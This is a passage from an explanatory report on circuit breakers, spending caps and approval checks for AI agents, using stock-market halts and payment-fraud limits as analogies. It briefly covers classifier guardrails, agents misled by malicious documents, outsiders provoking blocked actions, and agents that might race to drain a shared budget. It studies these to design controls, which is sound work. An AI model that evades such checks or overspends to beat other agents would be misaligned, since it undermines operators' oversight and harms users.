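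Preventing this loss requires a check before the agent acts. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as Podala Narasimha's policy, which refuses any agent's attempt to delete a running workload and requires the agent to propose the change for review. A guardrail can also cover actions that nobody listed in advance. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model evaluates each action before it runs. Anthropic says this classifier blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

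*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also scores actions for reversibility but judges a sequence by its lowest-scoring step. One irreversible action therefore brings the whole sequence's score to zero, and the software refuses any sequence that scores below 0.8. People still have to set the underlying weights by hand. In simulated customer-service work, the check raised average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and subject. For the agent that had done best on airline bookings, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The experiment shows that blocking actions can reduce task performance, but task scores don't measure how much harm the check prevented.

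Too many checks would also interrupt most of an agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded test runs under a policy that required approval for any action that could not be cleanly undone, and for some actions that could leak data. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. A narrower rule should interrupt far less often, since Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible.

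Operators can also make the deletion less dangerous. Zhai and colleagues argue that the effort needed to undo an action depends on the action, not the agent's capability, so a better tool can reduce it. If the delete command moved records into storage for 30 days, the operator could reverse a mistaken deletion and count it as an ordinary error.

### Small harms to many people

An agent that overcharges 20,000 customers by 40 cents each takes $8,000. Few of them will complain, and the company's accounts will show a gain. A breaker with a separate budget for each customer would never trip. If each charge scored 0.001 against an irreversibility budget of 5, the breaker would halt the agent after 5,000 customers, but rounding the score down to zero would let the agent continue indefinitely.

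Adding up losses across all customers solves that problem but can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 200 of an agent's 100,000 requests are in Welsh and it gets half of them wrong. If it handles everything else perfectly, it has only 100 failures and meets a 99.9% success target. Google similarly warns that when operators pool several small services, one can fail completely without the total showing a significant problem. Separate counts for each group would reveal such failures, provided the operator thought of the group beforehand.

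Other people may not appear in the records at all. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly screens out, or a stranger whose address it gives away, may never find out and so can't complain. The operator would have to audit the agent's decisions to find such cases.

### Which harms to count and which to block

An agent's losses can exceed the threshold before the breaker halts it, as its spending can. For harms other than spending, the excess depends on the largest single loss and on how long losses take to detect.

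A loss trigger suits harms that are individually small and show up quickly, such as failed calls, bounced payments, rejected records and repairs that don't work. If one action could do more damage than the loss budget allows, the operator needs to block it, require approval or make it reversible first. Such actions include deleting data without a copy, disclosing private information and making very large payments.

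Refunds need both a cap on each refund, which limits the largest single loss, and daily spot checks, which shorten the time until errors are known. Neither control works well for small harms spread over many people, because no single action looks bad enough to block and the loss meter may never record the total.

An operator who wants to replace approvals for a kind of action with an error budget also needs to know how often the agent gets that kind of action wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change live systems. So a low error rate in diagnosis is a poor basis for deciding how many mistakes to allow an agent that can delete or reconfigure things.

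## What have trading halts on stock exchanges shown?

Stock exchanges have halted trading automatically since 1988, so their record is far longer than that of AI agents. The record covers three controls: market-wide halts, price bands for single stocks, and limits on one firm's orders. Economists have mostly studied the first two, but the third is the closest match for an agent's budget.

### Markets, stocks and firms

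Market-wide trading halts in the US depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and several trading firms, a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day and not after 3:25 p.m.

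A price band applies to a single stock. The US version, which the SEC approved in May 2012, prevents trades after a large, sudden move in a stock's price, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. For most stocks, the band extends 5% or 10% either side of the price over the previous five minutes (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020, *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*). If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses for a few minutes.

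A limit on one firm takes effect before its orders reach the exchange. The firm's own software adds up how much the firm has at stake and blocks any order that would take the total past a set amount, while everyone else goes on trading.

An agent's budget also measures what one participant does and stops only that participant. A share index reflects the decisions of thousands of people. When it falls 7%, some may be panicking and others may be responding sensibly to bad news, but a market-wide halt stops them all.

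### Knight Capital's runaway router

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes a loop much like a runaway agent's.

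The router split large customer orders into small ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried the signal that switched it on. The program had once counted completed trades so that it could stop when an order was filled. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the program, so the server kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, or about 19,000 for each order.

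Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unexplained trades collected. The limit should have caught the problem, but no software connected it to the router, and the positions grew to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those as well.

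An automatic limit would have acted much sooner. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. A router that stopped ten seconds later would have left Knight with about $25 million of unwanted positions, which would have cost about $1.7 million at the same rate of loss.

US law already required such a limit under the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a pre-set amount of credit or capital, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also block obvious errors, such as duplicate orders or orders of an implausible size, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

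The rule limits exposure, the amount at stake, so it can apply before a loss occurs. Knight couldn't know its final loss until it had sold the shares, but it could measure its exposure from the first trade. An operator could likewise cap the total value of refunds an agent issues in a day, since it may take weeks to learn which refunds were wrong. The SEC also criticised Knight because some of its position limits didn't count orders it had sent but not yet completed, which are equivalent to an agent's calls in flight.

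Stopping the whole router would have disrupted a lot of legitimate trading, because it carried at least 1% of all US trading in listed shares and at first seven of its eight servers were working properly. The SEC suggested a more precise control, which would compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A server that receives 212 orders and sends out millions is clearly faulty, whatever its profit or loss. For an agent, the equivalent check would compare the number of paid calls with the number of tasks completed.

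One trading group at Knight did have true loss-triggered breakers. Its software automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their loss limits. The router had no similar breaker.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide halt after its CSI 300 index, which tracks 300 large companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

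*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) gives the times of each trip. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and trading halted for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. The index was down 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day.

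The regulator suspended the rule the same evening. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. The thresholds were also close together. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, whereas the first two US thresholds are six points apart.

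Investors had another reason to sell that week besides the rule. After the crash of 2015, the authorities had banned major shareholders from selling for six months, and the ban was now expiring. BOFIT attributes part of the turmoil to the expiry. On 7 January the regulator announced that it would keep part of the ban and let major shareholders sell no more than 1% of a company's shares. The halts and the expected sales came in the same four trading days, so the fall in prices alone can't show how much damage the rule did.

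### Why traders rush towards a limit

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which can worsen the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how it can arise even when every trader acts sensibly.

Suppose a pension fund must sell 100,000 shares today. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund plans to sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon. Then the market falls close to the threshold for a halt. If trading stops, the fund won't be able to sell the second half, so it sells everything now and accepts a worse price. Other funds do the same, which pushes the market down further and makes a halt more likely.

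The fund in this example has to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who don't have to, and still finds a magnet effect. In the model, two groups disagree about how fast a company will grow, and the optimists borrow to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares whenever the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, and bad news could leave them unable to repay, so they have to clear their debts before trading stops.

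As the price nears the threshold, the optimists sell early to avoid being caught with debts when trading halts. They sell to pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth. Each piece of bad news therefore moves the price more than it would without a breaker, which makes a halt more likely.

As a simplified example, suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $80. Without a breaker, the price in the model is an average weighted by each group's wealth, so if the optimists have 90% of the wealth, it is $98. When a halt begins, the price has to fall to the pessimists' $80. If each group had half the wealth, the price would start at $90 and fall by only $10. The disruption is therefore greatest when pessimists hold little of the wealth, which surprised the economists.

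In a 2017 draft of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang warned that a regulator who sets a threshold using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, because traders in those years had no reason to rush to trade before a halt. By this reasoning, even the estimate that China's rule would have tripped 20 times in the summer of 2015 was probably too low.

In the 2024 version of the model, Chen and colleagues find that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when people trade to share risk, because it stops useful trades, and more good when they trade on irrational beliefs. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare some crashes to bank runs, with a failure of coordination sending prices into a downward spiral. The standard remedy is a pause, which they consider poorly understood.

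A trading halt can greatly reduce a price fall when traders don't anticipate it. In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) simulated a market of 1,000 artificial traders and randomly turned some of their orders into mistaken sales. With no effective limit, the price fell by about 2,050 from a starting value of 10,000. A breaker that paused trading when the price moved by 100 within 10,000 time steps reduced the fall to 315. The artificial traders didn't anticipate the halt, so they had no reason to rush to trade before it, and the pause gave the errors time to end.

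The time window for measuring price changes mattered as much as the threshold. When Mizuta and Yagi kept the threshold at 100 but measured the change over only 1,000 steps, the price fell by 1,222. It had been dropping by about 50 every 1,000 steps, too slowly to trip the breaker at first.

### Did traders rush in China?

The largest study of the Chinese halts, *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023), found that share prices tended to fall further as the market approached its thresholds, which is known as a magnet effect. Xiang and Lu ran more than 150,000 regressions on over 30 million observations of trading in individual companies. The effect was stronger near 7% than near 5%, as the theory predicts, since investors lose more by being shut out for the rest of the day than for 15 minutes. The result held after they controlled for separate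 price limits on each stock and for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling.

The 30 million observations all come from four trips on two days, when every stock was exposed to the same news, including the end of the ban on sales. More trades from those two days can't show what the market would have done without the rule.

To deal with this problem, Jian and colleagues compared trading with and without the breaker. They analysed second-by-second prices of futures, which are contracts that follow the index, and included a period without the breaker in which the index moved far enough to have tripped it. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, but only when the breaker was in force. The ordinary trend and volatility of prices didn't change near the threshold in the ways the theory predicts, so the effect appeared only in the jumps.

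They also found that more traders wanted to trade immediately as a halt approached, but offers to trade with them didn't increase to match, as we would expect if traders were rushing to get out. The expiring ban is a good explanation for the selling that week, but a weaker one for why jumps clustered near the threshold. Jian and colleagues overlook the ban when they say there was no major economic news at the time.

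Another study used data from 2015, before the rule existed, and found no magnet effect between 5% and 7%. Investors had no halt to fear then, so the finding can't show that they ignored one in 2016. If anything, it supports the case against the rule, because it suggests that Chinese prices didn't normally speed up between those levels.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

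Evidence from other countries is divided. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies of the magnet effect, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most concern limits on individual stocks or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. The effect appears more often in stocks than in futures, perhaps because a trader locked out of one futures contract can often find a close substitute. Some studies of futures found that prices moved away from the limit. Many of the older studies used only one price a day, which can't reveal a rush that lasts a few minutes.

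Short pauses don't always produce a rush either. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges, and Sifat and Mohamad count it among the studies that found no effect. Together, the studies make a magnet effect likely in China in 2016, but they don't show that trading halts generally cause one.

### Three episodes in the United States

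The first US market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, resembled the Chinese ones. Trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen 350 points. Prices kept dropping after trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the index reached the second threshold, a 550-point loss, which closed the market early.

The thresholds were fixed numbers of points, and by 1997 share prices were so high that 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. Regulators later switched to percentage thresholds that required much larger falls. A dollar budget for agents can become outdated in the same way. A limit of $500 a day may be generous when an agent handles 100 tasks but far too tight when it handles 1,000.

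Price bands on single stocks caused trouble on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an SEC review that counted 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those 327 products averaged more than three halts each, although 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

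A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders compare the two. That morning, safeguards against a crash delayed the opening of nearly half the New York Stock Exchange shares that the funds held. Without those prices, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell fast enough to trigger halts in the funds too. Missing prices were only part of the explanation, since a large fund of Nasdaq companies also swung widely though all its shares had opened on time. Still, the episode shows how one safeguard can trigger another. If an operator halts an agent that supplies prices to nine purchasing agents, the nine may start making errors and trip their own breakers.

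The current US market-wide rule first halted trading in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 drove stocks down past the 7% threshold four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

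Unlike the Chinese halts, none of these halts led to a second one. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds and rejected a proposal to lower the first to 5%, citing earlier experience with limits that were too low. The WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect.

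Both reviews came from organisations with an interest in the rule, since exchanges run the halts. Hui Chen, the economist who led the work on the magnet effect, was less convinced. Chen told Vereckey, in the MIT business school article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that there were no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it neared the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

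Chen and colleagues tested their model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the magnet effect, but a market close to its threshold has already fallen a long way, usually on alarming news that would make trading more volatile even without a breaker. The WFE looked at something different, shares around four actual halts, so both results could be right.

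Three of the four halts also left little time for a rush during normal trading hours. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had started trading. Investors had been trying to sell overnight, but a separate limit had stopped the main futures contract from falling more than 5%. The exchange that runs it has since widened the limit to 7% to match the threshold for shares. It also reopens futures five minutes before shares after a halt, so that investors have a price to go by.

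Later changes have focused on making sure the halt works. The SEC published a revised New York Stock Exchange proposal in 2022, as the rule's trial period was ending. The proposal would require the exchange to take part in every industry-wide test and to help write a report after any halt. Trading firms that joined a test would have to report any failure to process the test messages.

### When would AI agents rush?

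A magnet effect needs participants who can tell that the threshold is near, would lose something if locked out, and can act sooner in ways that bring the halt closer. One agent with its own budget doesn't meet these conditions. If it has $10 left, it gains nothing by spending the money now rather than in an hour, because nobody else will take it in the meantime.

Agents that share a budget are in a different position. Suppose ten teams each run an agent, and the agents share a cap of $1,000 a day. By mid-afternoon they have spent $850. Each team has a $20 job that it might need before the evening, and on a normal day only three of the ten jobs turn out to be necessary. If every team waits until it knows whether it needs its job, the total reaches $910 and the breaker doesn't trip. But a team that can see the running total may worry that others will use up the remaining $150. If all ten run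 their jobs immediately, they try to spend $200, and the breaker halts every agent.

This would be a false trip, since nothing was wrong and nobody wanted the halt. It would also be hard to predict from spending records that predate the cap. Those records would show days that ended at $910, and the operator would reasonably conclude that a $1,000 cap left plenty of room. Chen and colleagues' warning about historical data applies here, so an operator introducing a shared cap should expect more trips than past spending suggests.

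Warnings could make the rush worse. From a message at 80% of a shared budget, every team would learn that a lockout may be coming, much as investors learned from the first Chinese halt that the market might soon close for the day. When only one agent uses the budget, the same message gives its operator time to look for a fault without causing a rush.

Agents that trade in the same market could produce the effect in its original form, since trading programs already react to prices and limits. It's less certain that agents sharing a budget would rush. Traders rush because they stand to lose money. An agent would rush only if its instructions or training made it put its own task ahead of the others, or if a person told it to hurry.

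Giving each team its own allowance removes the race but leaves some money unused. If the teams need to share, the operator can make a lockout less disruptive by shortening it. Xiang and Lu's finding that the pull was stronger near the threshold that closed the market for the whole day suggests that the length of a halt matters, although that threshold also came second, when investors were already alarmed. A team that hits an hourly cap can wait for the next hour, but one that expects to hit a monthly cap on the 20th faces ten days without its agent and has good reason to get its work in first.

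## What have payment and fraud limits shown?

A market-wide trading halt is rare and stops everyone, whereas a bank card limit applies to one card. Customers reach card limits so often that banks need them to cause little disruption. For example, a customer who has to enter a PIN for a sixth contactless purchase has tripped a limit but can still complete the purchase.

### Why banks ask for proof before they block

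A velocity limit caps the number or value of payments in a short period. It can catch thieves, who have reason to spend quickly before the owner reports the card stolen. But people also spend quickly on holiday or before Christmas, so a bank that blocked every card at its limit would mostly block honest customers.

Suppose 10,000 customers each make a €60 payment, and ten of the payments are fraudulent. A velocity limit flags eight of the frauds, along with 2% of the genuine payments, or about 200. Blocking all the flagged payments would prevent €480 of fraud and refuse €12,000 of genuine purchases, though shops would lose less because some customers would pay another way. If the bank instead asks for a code sent to the customer's phone before approving a flagged payment, and 90% of the genuine customers enter it, only about 20 genuine payments fail, along with any attempted by a thief who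 has only the card number.

Asking for proof also shows the bank how accurate its limit is. If 180 of the 208 flagged customers pass the check, most of the alarms were probably false. A bank that blocked the payments outright would have to learn this from complaints.

EU law makes proof the default for electronic payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the detailed rules for strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. After at most five failures in a row, the bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily. It must warn the customer before making a block permanent and offer a secure way to regain access. (Someone who enters wrong passwords for another person's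 account can cause such a lockout on purpose.)

An AI agent has no exact counterpart to a PIN. A PIN helps establish who is paying, but an operator usually knows which agent is acting and needs to know whether the action is right. A user can quickly confirm that they want a $300 flight, but no equally quick check can show that a database change is correct.

Banks face a similar problem when a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money, because the genuine customer will pass every identity check. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) describes a different remedy, under which a payment firm may delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect such a fraud and needs time to contact the customer. An agent misled by a malicious document resembles the tricked customer, since its credentials are valid but its reasons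 for paying are bad. An operator could likewise hold the suspicious payment for a person to check while the agent continues its other work.

### Counters that reset after authentication

The EU rules let a bank skip authentication for small payments, within these limits:

| Limit | Contactless payment in a shop | Small online payment |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total of previous payments since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
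| Number of payments since the last authentication | 5 | 5 |

A bank must apply the limit on single payments and either the limit on the number of payments or the limit on their total. Someone who buys only €4 coffees would need a PIN after five of them under the number limit, but after 38 under the total limit. The total limit is stricter for a thief making €50 purchases, who could spend €200 under it and €250 under the number limit. The thief can go €50 over the €150 total because the limit covers only previous payments. An agent's breaker that checks only past spending allows the same kind of overshoot.

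Both counters restart only when the customer authenticates, not after a set time, so a thief gains nothing by waiting. An agent's hourly budget, by contrast, restarts even if nobody has looked at what the agent did. An operator could apply the card rule to a customer-service agent by letting it issue $2,000 of refunds and restarting the count only after an employee has reviewed a sample of them. The drawback is that an agent that reaches the limit at night must stop until an employee is available.

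Even a limit that is easy to get past can do harm if the customer doesn't know how. A question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, describes customers whose cards reach their offline limit and are refused with a standard message, which doesn't give the reason or mention that the card would still work with a PIN. An agent that receives a bare error may keep retrying, as the accounting agent did. A refusal that identifies the limit and who can lift it would give the agent a reason to stop and ask.

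### Limits that widen as fraud falls

For larger online payments, the EU limit depends on the payment provider's record. A provider with less fraud may skip authentication on bigger payments:

| Largest payment without authentication | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

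The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments over 90 days divided by the value of all payments of that type. It includes payments that customers authenticated. It also counts fraud even if the provider later recovers the money, so recoveries don't lower the rate. Each payment must separately pass a real-time check for warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or a strange location.

A provider with €1 billion of online card payments and €500,000 of fraud in a quarter has a fraud rate of 0.05%, so it may skip authentication on payments up to €250. To skip it on payments up to €500, the provider would have to cut fraud to €100,000. If fraud instead rises to €700,000, the rate exceeds the 0.06% maximum for the €250 exemption, and the provider must tell its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses that exemption but keeps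 the one for payments up to €100. It can regain the €250 exemption after one quarter at or below 0.06%. The provider must have its fraud figures audited at least once a year.

The counters on a card can take effect at the next payment, while the bands take six months to tighten. This difference makes sense because a bank knows at once how much a customer has spent but may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent. Similarly, an operator that caps an agent's daily refunds could lower the cap for the next quarter when it discovers wrongful refunds, instead of halting the agent for an old fault.

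The bands would also be hard to trip deliberately. An outsider would have to add more than €100,000 of successful fraud to the example provider's total in each of two quarters, and this would only make customers authenticate more often. Small providers are more exposed, since just over €600 of fraud would push one with €1 million of payments in a quarter above 0.06%.

An operator could raise an agent's limits on similar terms. For instance, it might let a new refund agent pay up to $50 without approval, and raise that to $150 after a quarter with few errors. Twenty spot checks a day would cover 1,800 refunds in a quarter. In that sample, an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would make about 18 errors and one that gets 0.3% wrong would make about five, so the operator could tell them apart.

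However, a good record on $50 refunds is weak evidence that the agent will handle $150 refunds well. The EU rule partly avoids this problem by including larger, authenticated payments in the fraud rate, and an operator could do the same by including refunds that a person had to approve. The record also applies only to one version of the agent, so if the operator replaces the underlying language model, the limits should return to their starting level until the new version has its own record.

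### The UK removes its contactless caps

The UK used the same counters for contactless cards but with higher limits of £100 for one payment and £300 in total, or five payments in a row. According to *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, contactless fraud came to £41.5 million in 2023, about 6% of all unauthorised payment fraud. Neopay (2025), a consultancy, quotes an industry estimate that criminals took about 1.3p of every £100 spent by contactless, compared with 6p across all unauthorised fraud.

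On 19 March 2026 the FCA replaced the caps with a rule that lets banks set their own limits, provided they identify each exempt payment as low-risk. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) reports that 84% of public respondents opposed the plan, many because they expected more fraud. The FCA answered that banks must still refund most unauthorised payments and so have a financial reason to prevent them. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that under the FCA's guidance a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a bank is exempting payments that don't qualify.

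It's too early to judge the change by its results. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, said most customers would see no immediate difference. The low fraud rate before 2026 doesn't show that the caps were unnecessary, because they were in force at the time.

The FCA did not estimate how much the change would increase fraud or reduce inconvenience. It assumed that banks would keep their existing limits in the short term, and neither supporters nor opponents sent it any data. The UK government cites an independent review which found that the authentication standards had reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome. That finding supports asking for proof less often, but an operator can't use it to decide how many good actions are worth delaying to prevent one bad one. An operator can start to measure this tradeoff on its own agent by counting how often a person approves a held action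 unchanged.

Most major UK high street banks already let customers choose their own contactless limit, but the industry told the FCA that fewer than 1% of those who could change it did so. If people are as passive about their agents' budgets, most agents will run on the developer's default budget.

The EU is revising its rules too, though the counters and bands still apply as of early December 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted a new payments law on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The main provisions would take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.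 The law firm A&L Goodbody, in its guide *PSD3 and PSR*, expects new technical standards to replace the current ones and adjust the exemptions, possibly with different thresholds for businesses and consumers.

### Merchants penalised for other people's fraud

Card networks also set limits for merchants. Visa (2025) adds up the fraud reports and disputes on a merchant's online and other remote payments each month, and divides the total by the number of payments settled. In the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific, the threshold for an excessive ratio fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. To count as excessive, a merchant must also have at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. A merchant with 100,000 payments reaches that minimum at a ratio of 1.5%, but one with 20,000 payments reaches it only at 7.5%.

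The minimum count keeps small merchants from being penalized for a few bad sales. Mastercard's minimum is much lower than Visa's. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*, a payment processor's guide, lists Mastercard's thresholds as 100 chargebacks and a ratio of 1.5%. A shop with 100 chargebacks on 5,000 payments, a ratio of 2%, would reach both thresholds but fall far short of Visa's minimum.

Visa sets stricter limits for acquirers, the banks and payment companies that process payments for merchants. An acquirer is "above standard" when the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5%, and "excessive" at 0.7%. If an acquirer has ten merchants of equal size, nine with a ratio of 0.3% and one with 3%, its overall ratio is 0.57%, which gives it good reason to correct or drop the tenth merchant. According to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, Visa charges fees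 after more than one breach in 12 months, and the usual fee for an excessive ratio is $8 per dispute or fraud report, so 1,500 in a month would cost $12,000. When an acquirer's ratio is excessive, the $8 fee applies only to merchants whose own ratio is at least 0.5%.

Other people can raise a merchant's ratio. Criminals test stolen card numbers by trying them in an online shop. Visa sets a separate threshold for this traffic, at 300,000 attempts a month and 20% of all payment requests. A shop with 1.2 million genuine requests a month would reach both limits if criminals added 300,000 tests.

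Declined attempts also count towards the threshold, so the shop's count rises even if every stolen card fails. The shop can keep its count down only by stopping the tests before they reach Visa. The same rule would apply if a rival had sent the traffic to get the shop into trouble.

Visa excludes from the ratio disputes that the merchant settles early through approved services, and fraud reports that the merchant can rebut with certain evidence, though both exclusions depend on when Visa extracts the data. It lists no exclusion for merchants under attack by card testers, or for disputes that the merchant eventually wins. Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026), a software vendor's guide, also concludes that disputes a merchant wins stay in the ratio.

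A breaker that counts an agent's blocked actions works like Visa's count of declined attempts. Blocked actions do no damage, but they still bring the halt closer, and an outsider may be able to provoke them. The operator could keep a separate count of the attempts that each outsider's messages prompt, and stop handling that outsider's messages instead of halting the agent.

### Agents with permission to pay

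An agent that holds a user's full card details can spend up to the card's limit. A delegated payment credential restricts the agent further, for example to spending up to $200 at one named shop until Friday. A thief who stole the credential would face the same limits.

Under EU rules, when a customer authenticates an online payment, the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, and changing either cancels it. A customer can also approve a batch of payments with one code that covers the total and the named payees. This would work for an agent that pays ten known suppliers, but not for one that is still comparing shops, because the user can't name the payee or the price in advance.

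Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a more flexible system for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The owner sets the rules beforehand, and software runs eight checks on each payment. The checks cover the amount, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether the agent has paid this recipient before, the balance that would remain, and the overall budget. If a payment fails a check, the owner receives a request to approve it. Raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint scan.

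Wang assumes that an attacker may have taken control of the agent. The software therefore reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself instead of relying on the agent's description. It also keeps the running totals where the agent can't change them. These protections fail if the agent can reach the function that signs payments without going through the checks.

Using several checks at once makes theft harder but also stops more legitimate payments. If each of the eight checks wrongly stopped 1% of legitimate payments, and their errors were independent, together they would stop 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or holding no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but these figures are hypotheses for a future test. At the 5% limit, an agent making 200 legitimate payments a day would interrupt its owner about ten times a day.

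### Who pays when the limit fails

A spending limit caps the size of a loss, but who bears the loss depends on the law or a contract. UK banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments. The Portugal Brief reports that the new EU rules would also require banks, under certain conditions, to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank within 15 business days.

It's less clear who should pay when an agent with a valid credential buys the wrong thing. The user gave the agent permission to spend, but didn't choose that purchase. In July 2026 the UK government asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, reports that the FCA is also considering new rules and that the industry has not settled who is liable.

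Who pays for bad purchases and needless halts will affect where operators set their thresholds. An operator whose customers bear the agent's losses has reason to set the threshold too high, because a halt costs the operator money and a bad purchase doesn't. An operator that refunds every bad purchase but owes nothing for a needless halt has reason to set it too low. Banks have a similar incentive to refuse too many payments if they must refund fraud but don't compensate customers whose cards they wrongly decline. However, a customer who is refused too often can switch to another bank. An operator that had to pay for both kinds of error would have a reason to look for the threshold that minimizes their combined cost.

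## How should a threshold be set when nobody is trying to trip it?

To find the threshold with the lowest combined cost, an operator can add up two expected costs for each day the agent runs:

expected cost = (chance of a false trip × halt cost) + (chance of a fault × loss before the halt)

Raising the threshold lowers the first cost and raises the second, and the agent's own records give an estimate of both chances.

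### The cheapest threshold for a refund agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to issue refunds. On a normal day, wrongful refunds total $200 on average, with a standard deviation of $80. Halting the agent costs $3,000 in staff time and lost business. On 1% of days, a fault makes the agent issue wrongful refunds until the breaker trips, so each fault costs the company about the threshold amount.

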